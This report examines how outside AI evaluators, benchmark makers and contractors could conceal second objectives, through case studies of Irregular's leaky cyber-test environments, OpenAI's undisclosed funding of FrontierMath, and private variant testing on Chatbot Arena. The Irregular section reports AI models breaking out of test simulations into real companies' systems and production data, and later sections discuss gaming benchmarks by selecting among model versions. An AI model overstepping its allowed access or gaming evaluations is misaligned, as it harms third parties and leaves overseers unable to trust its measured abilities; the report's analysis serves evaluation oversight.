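# Detecting hidden second objectives in third-party AI evaluators and subcontracted developers

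## Concealed purposes in outside AI work, and what can reveal them

A hidden second objective is a purpose that an outside party pursues while performing its declared role and does not disclose to those who rely on its work. The problem is familiar from auditing and espionage, and it has become a practical one in AI because the companies that build large models hand much of the work to outsiders. These outsiders write and run tests, supply training data, write code, and certify that a company follows its own safety rules. Any of them could also be serving an undisclosed funder, a rival, a state, or their own commercial interests.

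### What the outsiders can see and change

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices, and they often get the closest view of an unreleased model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three jobs for them: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by methods of their own choosing, and providing expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity. The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the information they need, and developers to protect their training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

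Even the minimum access can expose a lot of sensitive information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, sorts the data it holds into four classes of sensitivity, and a competitor would pay for nearly everything in the top two. The second-highest class includes credentials for unreleased models, for models without their production safeguards, and for the hidden chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The highest class covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

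Evaluators also influence what other people believe about a model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based that judgement partly on non-public data, so outside readers cannot fully retrace it. A dishonest evaluator in the same position could bias such a judgement in either direction.

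The other outsiders mostly see less of the model, though some of them can change more. Benchmark makers write the questions and scoring rules that developers use to compare their models, and could show one developer the questions early. Subcontracted developers are outside firms or people who produce data, code, test environments or models for an AI developer. A data supplier learns from its instructions what the developer wants its next model to do, and the developer then trains that model on what the supplier delivers. A coding contractor may hold passwords and can alter software directly. Compliance auditors do not change the product, but they read internal records and issue certificates that regulators and customers act on.

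### Purpose, interest, bias and error

Concealed purposes affect the work in different ways. Some distort the results, as when a tester goes easy on a client it hopes to keep. Others leave the work intact but leak information, so an evaluator could run flawless tests and still sell the client's release date. Others add something to the work, such as slanted training data or a back door in a program. Sometimes the goal is the position itself, as with the North Korean IT workers who take remote contracts under false identities. These differences affect which checks are useful, since repeating an evaluator's tests might expose distorted results but would never reveal that it had sold a release date.

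People easily confuse a hidden second objective with a conflict of interest, which is a tie or incentive that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does and whether or not anyone discloses it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives an example from METR, which disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. Because METR disclosed this conflict, readers can take it into account. An evaluator that left out such a tie would have an undisclosed conflict, which is worse, but it might still have no purpose beyond the declared one. The tie is a reason to look for a hidden purpose, but it doesn't show that one exists.

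Unconscious bias is harder to distinguish from a deliberate slant, because the results may look the same. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may give the developer the benefit of the doubt in every close call and sincerely deny doing so. But it isn't lying, following a second set of instructions, or secretly reporting to anyone. Honest errors don't systematically favor anyone, though one may suit somebody by chance.

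So the size of the harm is very weak evidence of which of these was at work. The clearest example is Irregular, a testing contractor.

### Irregular: serious harm without a shown motive

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. In the most serious case described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies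 in May.

The usual explanation, misconfiguration, comes from the parties themselves. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), and OpenAI used much the same words in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Anthropic first described a misunderstanding with its partner, in which neither side knew that the test machines had internet access. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic placed the fault "inside a third-party evaluation environment". In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for giving an invented company in one test the same name as a real web domain. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later also cited time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm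 Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

Irregular and the developers all have something to lose. Irregular would much rather be found to have made a mistake than to have acted on purpose, and the developers chose Irregular and could have checked its set-up. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows of the breaches only because the companies chose to report them. They have a stake as well, because they are arguing for a bill to license independent verifiers. Anthropic carried out its review jointly with Irregular, in the spirit of what engineers call a blameless postmortem, an inquiry into what failed that sets aside whose fault it was. That is a sensible way to repair a system, but it doesn't involve looking for a motive. Anthropic did look for hidden goals, but in its models, and found no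 evidence of any. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Based on what is public, error still looks like the better explanation. The same fault affected four competing developers, which fits a shared defect better than a plan to hurt or favour one of them. Irregular also had no obvious gain and suffered considerable embarrassment. This evidence is circumstantial, but there should be more direct evidence of who set the network access for these tests, when, and who approved it. There should also be evidence of whether anyone had raised the problem earlier and got no response, and whether anyone at the company looked at, copied or used what the models took. An honest mistake should leave ordinary evidence, such as a default setting that nobody changed, an email in which two people mean different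 things by "isolated", or stolen data that nobody opened. A deliberate act would more likely leave an unexplained change, an edited record, or signs that someone went back for the data.

Some of that evidence depends on records that a contractor must start keeping beforehand. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, proposes that every run leave a dated record of the test environment's version, the network policy actually in force, the list of permitted targets and the safeguards on the model. The idea comes from ordinary software practice, where a company wants to know months later what configuration ran and who approved it. A contract clause promising that the environment is isolated cannot replace this record, which has to be useful when that promise turns out to be false.

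Records of that kind would also resolve some open questions in the published accounts. Anthropic wrote that its three incidents arose in three different test scenarios, but Irregular traced the whole issue to a single one. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, counted three incompatible explanations of the name clash in Irregular's post: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation, and a domain that became a problem only after the test was designed. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. By contrast, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had its own testing incident that summer, had published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

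Irregular was also slow to disclose the extent of the problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's later statement that it had notified the relevant developers, including Google, in late July. Irregular was therefore withholding information in early August, but a confidentiality clause would produce the same silence, and Irregular wrote that it had timed its post out of respect for its customers' own disclosures.

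Such reticence is not unusual. Manifold Security, a security vendor, counted 59 public incidents of AI agents doing harm that their operators did not intend, and found that only 24% of the disclosures fully gave the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. If honest companies disclose this little, an incomplete disclosure is weak evidence of dishonesty.

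### Five sources of evidence

An investigator who suspects a hidden second objective can examine declarations, ownership and money, conduct and access logs, and the work product, or have someone else repeat the work, though each method misses different things.

Asking for a declaration takes the least effort. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which includes questions about conflicts of interest and test conditions. Under it, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days for a pre-release evaluation but that it got only four. The standard says at least 20 are often necessary. NPR found this in a public disclosure, and readers of an evaluation need this kind of information. But a party with a purpose to hide will fill in the form falsely, and if no one asks, a fact may go undisclosed,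 as the identity of the funder of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath did at first. A signed declaration can still help if the truth comes out, because the investigator can then point to a false statement and not just an omission.

Ownership and payment records can reveal interests that a party left out of its declaration, because the party doesn't fully control the traces left by company registers, investors and payments. For example, Irregular raised $80 million in a round led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and an investigator would want to know what else those firms own. This method works poorly when money passes through intermediaries, and worse when a single employee takes a private payment or acts out of loyalty. It can also turn up too many links to identify a suspect. Irregular openly worked for four rival developers at once, so a money trail leads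 to all four.

Logs are the most direct of the five kinds of evidence because they record what people and programs did with their access, but someone has to find the relevant entries. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that mattered, or about one in 23,500. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and by then counted four incidents, including one from January that it had not found until August. Irregular, another company, says the search is difficult because logs of work that involves attacking systems are full of attacks, and monitoring tools flag the legitimate ones along with the rest. The same problem applies to human testers.

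Logs have two deeper gaps. An evaluator authorised to read a document leaves the same log entry whether it reads for the evaluation or for a rival, and the party under suspicion often keeps the logs.

Examining the work product means checking the delivered report, dataset, program or model for signs that its maker slanted it or hid something in it. This can work well when the examiner knows what to look for. It is weak at detecting omissions, since a report that leaves out an awkward result may still be accurate in every sentence. The Frontier Model Forum notes a related limit: reviews of a test's design cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. A flaw may also look the same whether its maker planted it or overlooked it, so this evidence is better at showing that something is wrong than at showing why.

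The remaining option is for someone else to repeat the work, which auditors call a back-check when it covers part of an earlier auditor's work. The Forum suggests concentrating replication on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold, which are also the results a dishonest evaluator would have most reason to alter. Replication requires a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and developers may be unable to share all of this safely. Models also vary from run to run, so two honest teams will get somewhat different results, and small distortions can be mistaken for this variation. Replication also can't reveal a hidden purpose that doesn't affect the results.

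### What a flag is worth

Suppose an investigator has a good check, built from any of these sources. How much should a positive result count? The numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses 1,000 contractors, of whom 5 conceal a purpose. The check catches 90% of the concealers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Applied to all 1,000, it flags on average 4.5 of the 5 concealers, together with 5% of the other 995, which makes 49.75 innocent contractors. The share of flagged contractors who are guilty is

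4.5 / (4.5 + 49.75) ≈ 8%.

Although the check is right about 95% of the time, more than nine in ten of those it flags have done nothing wrong. The innocent so outnumber the guilty that even a small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Now give everyone on the list a second check of equal quality, independent of the first. It flags 90% of the 4.5 concealers, leaving 4.05, and 5% of the 49.75 innocents, leaving about 2.5. The share rises to

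4.05 / (4.05 + 2.49) ≈ 62%.

The same calculation is quicker using odds. The starting odds are 5 to 995, and each flag multiplies them by 18, because a concealer is 18 times as likely as an innocent contractor to set off the check (90% against 5%). Requiring two flags gives stronger evidence, but the developer then misses about one concealer in five, compared with one in ten with a single check.

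The result also depends on the figure of 5 concealers in 1,000. Nobody knows the real figure, because purposes that stay concealed are never counted. If there were 50 concealers in 1,000, one flag alone would be correct about 49% of the time. This supports checking hardest where there is already some reason for suspicion.

The jump from 8% to 62% happens only if the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent contractor flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent contractor to be flagged by the second. Often that is false. Suppose the first check flagged people for routing their work through a foreign server, and the second looks at login locations. An innocent contractor who lives abroad will trip both. If the second check flags half of the wrongly flagged contractors, instead of the one in twenty in the example, about 25 innocent contractors remain beside the 4 concealers,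 and the guilty share is only 14%. Running the identical check twice would leave it at 8%.

Real checks share more than that. Two reviewers may work from the same documents, supplied by the contractor. A developer reviewing logs may rely on logs that the vendor keeps, or may work with the vendor, as Anthropic did in its first inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of advanced models, so the second opinion may come from people who know the first team, use its methods and depend on the same developers for access. A contractor that has prepared a false story will have prepared it for every reviewer, so the checks also fail together when the contractor is guilty.

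The Irregular incidents are an example of honest error. Four large developers used the same contractor, which an observer might have counted as four separate layers of oversight. Anthropic found the fault in July, in runs going back months, and only because an unrelated breach at OpenAI prompted it to look. Meta learned of its case from Irregular.

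## FrontierMath: a benchmark with an undisclosed funder

Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, has admitted that it kept its funder's role from the public and from many contributors. It is still unclear whether this damaged the results. In the Irregular case, by contrast, the harm is public but the motive is unconfirmed.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch, a nonprofit institute that studies trends in AI, runs models on the problems and publishes the scores. It keeps nearly all of the problems secret because a model trained on a problem and its answer can get it right without being able to work it out. Readers therefore need to know who could see the problems to interpret a FrontierMath score.

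### How the tie came out

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI under a contract that required Epoch to get permission before publicly naming OpenAI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. It did not receive permission in time, and the first version of the paper did not mention OpenAI.

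On 20 December, OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. No earlier model had scored above 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch added a footnote that day to the fifth version of its paper, thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from the footnote that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them, and could read the solutions.

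More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. A contractor for Epoch wrote on the discussion forum LessWrong that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and that most of them believed only Epoch would use the work. The contractor complained that the contributors had heard nothing about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. The mathematician Carina Hong separately reported that six contributors had not known of OpenAI's exclusive access, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work", and that Epoch should have refused any deal that kept it from telling them.

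The contract, which Besiroglu cited, only partly explains why Epoch disclosed so little. Epoch concedes that it was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it did not tell many of them. It also waited until January to explain the ownership and access terms, although OpenAI had let it announce the partnership in December. This may have been disorganisation, if the people recruiting mathematicians had little to do with the contract. Or someone may have withheld the information because they realised that some mathematicians would refuse to take part. The public accounts fit either explanation.

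### Ownership, access and a verbal promise

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems. Under the terms that Epoch published in January 2025, OpenAI could see all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch may test any company's model on the set and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Rival developers therefore had to accept scores on a test that a competitor owned and could study. This gave OpenAI an advantage comparable to the selective private testing that some developers had on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

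Epoch's main protection was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, since the parties can later disagree about what it covered. A written agreement would have fixed that, but Epoch could not see OpenAI's training data and would probably not have noticed a breach.

The promise was also narrow. A developer could build twenty versions of a model, run each on the problems, and keep the best. After enough rounds of this, the surviving model would suit the benchmark unusually well, even though none of the problems had entered its training data. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, raised this possibility when he asked OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". When Meyer (2025) reported the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, OpenAI had not yet answered a question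 about its use of the problems in training o3. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, did say publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders cannot check that either.

### What a holdout set can verify

A holdout set is the part of a benchmark that the tester keeps from the developer. The tester compares the model's score on the withheld problems with its score on the problems the developer has. If the two groups are equally hard, a model that did well because of prior exposure will do worse on the withheld problems. Montti reported in Search Engine Journal that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch would choose the holdout at random from a larger set. Random choice makes the groups equally hard, apart from luck.

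The holdout was not ready when OpenAI announced its 25.2% score. Besiroglu's apology described it as a safeguard already in place, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until the holdout test was done.

Glazer also promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the holdout problems and called the planned test "airtight". But the published terms give OpenAI the problem statements. A company that wanted to cheat could hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, which at a few hours or days each is affordable for a large developer. Withholding only the solutions therefore protects better against accidental leaks than against deliberate cheating. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated in this way.

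Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the access terms as of early 2026 and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on both kinds of problem. Tiers 1–3 are the base set, and Tier 4 is a later, harder set that OpenAI also commissioned.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
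| Score on the holdout | 42% | 55% |

The model scored ten points higher on the Tier 1–3 problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, as one would expect if access had helped, but thirty points lower on those in Tier 4. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, a model that solves about half of them will show a gap of 15 points or more by chance about one time in twenty. A holdout of this size would reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but it could easily miss a modest advantage.

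The Tier 4 holdout is smaller, but Epoch withholds the statements as well as the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, five of them in the holdout. If access made no difference, one would expect three or four of the eight to be in the holdout.

Honest errors have turned out to be a larger problem for the benchmark than anything anyone has shown about OpenAI's access. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Wrong answers in the key can help an investigator, because a model that had learned the key would be more likely to repeat them than a model that solved the problems.

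### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that two days later Epoch published its own test, in which the model solved about 10% of the problems. Several things had changed since the earlier test, in which o3 solved 25%, so the drop is less suspicious than it looks.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations for the drop. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its attempts). It may have let the model compute for longer on each problem. The problems also differed, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290. The model had changed too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for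 cost and speed. The drop was not limited to the benchmark that OpenAI owned. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning benchmark, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview.

The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 solved, and 10% of 290 is about 29. If the later set contains the earlier one, the released model solved at most 29 of the original 180 problems, compared with about 45 for the December version. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the scaffold, the computing time, or some advantage OpenAI gained from its access.

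Memorisation is a poor explanation, though. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems, but a model trained on them would have kept that advantage when Epoch ran the test and scored far above ten percent. The result is weaker evidence against subtler help, such as choosing among versions of the model by their FrontierMath scores, because that could have favoured only the December version. A controlled test would run one version of o3, with the same scaffold and computing time, on problems OpenAI had and problems it did not have.

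### Epoch's defence and its critics

Epoch apologised for the secrecy but defended the sponsorship. Hard problems are expensive to commission, and Epoch had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch describes OpenAI's ownership of the questions as typical of commissioned work, and argues that industry sponsors make a benchmark more useful to the field. This is a fair defence of taking the money. But unlike most clients, OpenAI went on to announce a record score on the benchmark, and its audience needed to know then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and owned the questions.

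Marcus called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", and said OpenAI had staged it to look closer to human-level AI than it was. The economist Paul Romer wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" and, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, stressed that OpenAI had paid in secret and received privileged access in return. Both are right that people were misled, but neither the secrecy nor the access shows that the o3 score was false. The benchmark did not collapse, and in 2026 Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, worked with Epoch to evaluate a DeepMind system on FrontierMath.

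I think this counts as a hidden second objective for the contributors who did not know about the funder. They believed they were helping to build an independent test, but they were also producing private property for a single developer.

Readers of Epoch's scores were relying on an evaluator with an undisclosed conflict of interest. That is less serious than choosing problems or grading answers to suit OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Epoch did either, and its April result embarrassed OpenAI, its funder.

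### The terms in 2026

Epoch AI's benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In *Our funding*, Epoch commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The same page lists three engagements with OpenAI: the original benchmark, a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data, and work on a newer benchmark, Open Problems. It also discloses that Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

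The page gives dollar amounts for nearly all of the larger donations to Epoch but none for its commissioned work, and it may omit engagements under $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a repeat client, but not how much of Epoch's budget depends on OpenAI.

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, is designed in a way that removes part of the problem. It names its funder, Schmidt Sciences, in the first line. Its questions are ones that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, so there are no known solutions for a sponsor to see. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed answers, and promises to grant it uniformly and give no one exclusive rights.

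### What disclosure could have caught

A full disclosure in November 2024 would have revealed the sponsor, the ownership and the exclusive access. Contributors could have declined to take part, and readers could have discounted the o3 score on the day it appeared. The disclosure would not have revealed whether OpenAI used the problems to improve its models. The wording of a disclosure form also matters. If the only question were whether the paper acknowledged its sponsor, the December footnote would be enough. Useful questions would be who paid, who owns the test, who can see the answers, and whether any contract limits what the evaluator may say.

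Evaluation reports rarely answer such questions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report by hand on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The scores measured only how much a report disclosed, so a report that stated and justified its lack of outside review could still earn full marks for that component.

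The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested, averaging 1.25, and on how they tested it, averaging 1.15. The average for access and resources was 0.35, and 13 of the 20 reports did not specify what access or resources the evaluators had. The average was 0.15 for what the study calls integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid and what conflicts of interest they had. Seventeen reports gave no detail on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. The other three mostly described the contracts of people who had taken the tests to provide a human comparison, rather than those of the evaluators. All three reports that scored above zero on integrity came from developers. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero.

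The sample is small, and the researchers picked it for its focus on advanced systems, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. A report may also omit a conflict statement because the evaluator has nothing to declare. These omissions are so common that they are weak evidence of a hidden sponsor, as with the incomplete incident disclosures. If every evaluator with a hidden sponsor says nothing about conflicts, and 85% of honest evaluators also say nothing, in line with the 17 reports out of 20, then silence multiplies the odds of a hidden sponsor by 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If only 5% of honest evaluators were silent, it would multiply the odds by 20.

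Few rules push evaluators in that direction. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and 2 called for disclosure about access. They also warn that disclosures are hard to verify. An honest evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause may be unable to answer, but it can refuse to sign a contract that forbids it from disclosing that such a clause exists.

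## Chatbot Arena: finding unequal treatment in a public leaderboard

The public learned about OpenAI's rights over FrontierMath only when the parties chose to explain them. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote, was easier to investigate because anyone can use it. In early 2025, researchers gathered evidence there that a few large developers were testing many unreleased models and leaving most of the scores unpublished. The researchers could measure how unequal the treatment was but could not tell from outside why the organisers allowed it.

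### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and receives answers from two models, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor votes by pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad) and only then sees the models' names, so nobody can vote for a brand. The site chooses which models answer, and it changes how often it draws each one over time. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

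Simply counting wins would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best fits all the recorded votes. Ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)),

where A and B stand for the two scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its battles against the other, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%. Some models sit only a few points apart, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

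### Asking the models who made them

The main audit of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. They asked the organisers about it in November 2024 and learned during those discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants at once.

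There was already a hint of this in the public rankings. A Google model reached first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model retook the lead the next day. A company would be unlikely to retake the lead that quickly if it tested only one model at a time.

The researchers combined about two million past battles with snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, which covered 243 models from 42 developers. None of this revealed the private tests, because the site appears to remove those battles from its published data. So from January to March 2025 the researchers ran a program that used the site like an ordinary visitor and collected 5,864 battles, at about 150 a day. The program asked both models "Who are you?", then asked a trivial question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes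 from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so these votes should not have affected the rankings.

Singh and colleagues used the answers to attribute 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, which brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs and could not identify 14 variants.

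A model's statement about its own origin is imperfect evidence. Several experimental systems that belonged to the site's own team claimed to be ChatGPT, and a small company's model built on Meta's freely available Llama models might claim to come from Meta. Seven of Meta's 27 variants were identified from only 18 answers in total. Without those seven, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google, and the organisers did not dispute the count in their reply. A more important caveat is that Meta was about to release Llama 4, so its total reflects a busy period, and another company might have come top in a different three months. The later conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta, but adds that the model the company eventually released entered the leaderboard in second place.

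### Who received the battles

The audit also found large differences in how much of the site's data each developer received. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% and Google's 19.2%. They estimated that 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% combined, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

Arena data is useful for training as well as ranking. A developer that serves its model through its own systems sees every question visitors ask it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. To estimate how much the questions help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions, with another AI model judging the answers.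 The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the copies had mostly learned to do well on Arena's kind of question.

One OpenAI model and one of Google's private variants each appeared in 34% of the battles that the program saw in a single day. The highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Comparing best days exaggerates the gap, because a developer with many models has more chances of a lucky day, but luck does not explain a tenfold difference. A model that the site draws 3.3% of the time would appear about five times in 150 battles, and even on the best of fifty days it would rarely appear more than a dozen times, or 8%.

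The evidence on removals is weaker. The site listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, most without an announcement. A retired model's score can become misleading because visitors' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that left early keeps a score based on the older mix. But the difference between groups was modest, since about 88% of the open models had gone, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones. With roughly 120 models in each group, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if the site ignored who made a model. The evidence that the site failed to announce removals is much stronger than the evidence that it was biased in choosing them.

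### The best of ten

Private testing can inflate a score even when nobody cheats and every vote is sincere. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and each one's score is its true value plus a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 10 points, about what 1,200 votes would give. A single variant is as likely to score too high as too low, but the highest of the ten scores is too low only about one time in a thousand.

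A normally distributed error of this size stays below 15 points 93.3% of the time, so the chance that all ten errors stay below 15 is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The best score is therefore at least 15 points too high about half the time, and on average it is 15.4 points too high. If the developer publishes only that score, readers will see an improvement that doesn't exist.

The excess grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes:

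| Equally good variants tested | Average excess after 1,200 votes each | Average excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues use a simpler formula, the error multiplied by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. For ten variants and a 10-point error, it gives 21 points, which is too high because the formula is accurate only for very large N.

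They also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. A developer free to choose between the two scores would publish the 1069 and rank higher without having a better model.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose 50 variants differ in true quality by a typical 20 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The best published score will be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's visitors, and about 4 are error. The competition can still be unfair, because a rival with one submission has to beat the best of 50, and the winning variant may suit Arena's visitors better than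 it suits other people.

### The organisers' reply

By then the team behind the site called itself LMArena. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it thanked the researchers for their feedback but disputed most of their main claims.

LMArena's best objection was to the size of the boost. The researchers had claimed that private testing could add about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers pointed out that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen how much the variants differed. They also objected that the simulation mixed real differences in quality with random error, and argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's own simulation put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table above gives 14 for that case, so there is little disagreement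 left about identical variants. The researchers replied that assuming identical variants is unrealistic, according to The Decoder. They also revised their figure to about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the revised paper still gives 100 points for ten.

LMArena added, correctly, that the error fades as new visitors vote after a model's release, but this takes time. The site used to announce a model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of private testing. With ten equally good variants, the top score at that point would be about 12 points too high on average. Another 2,000 votes would halve the error if the site weights old and new votes equally, but the developer would have announced its ranking by then.

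The organisers replied that the two scores for the identical copies agree within their margins of error. That is also true, but it doesn't address the point about choosing between them.

The organisers rejected the charge of favouritism. They wrote that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. They noted that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the researchers' own experiment, and Cohere had never tested privately before then. The organisers also denied having an unstated policy, pointing to rules for testing unreleased models that they had published in March 2024. Yet in the same reply they promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer may test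 multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules did not make this clear, and a small lab could easily have missed the opportunity.

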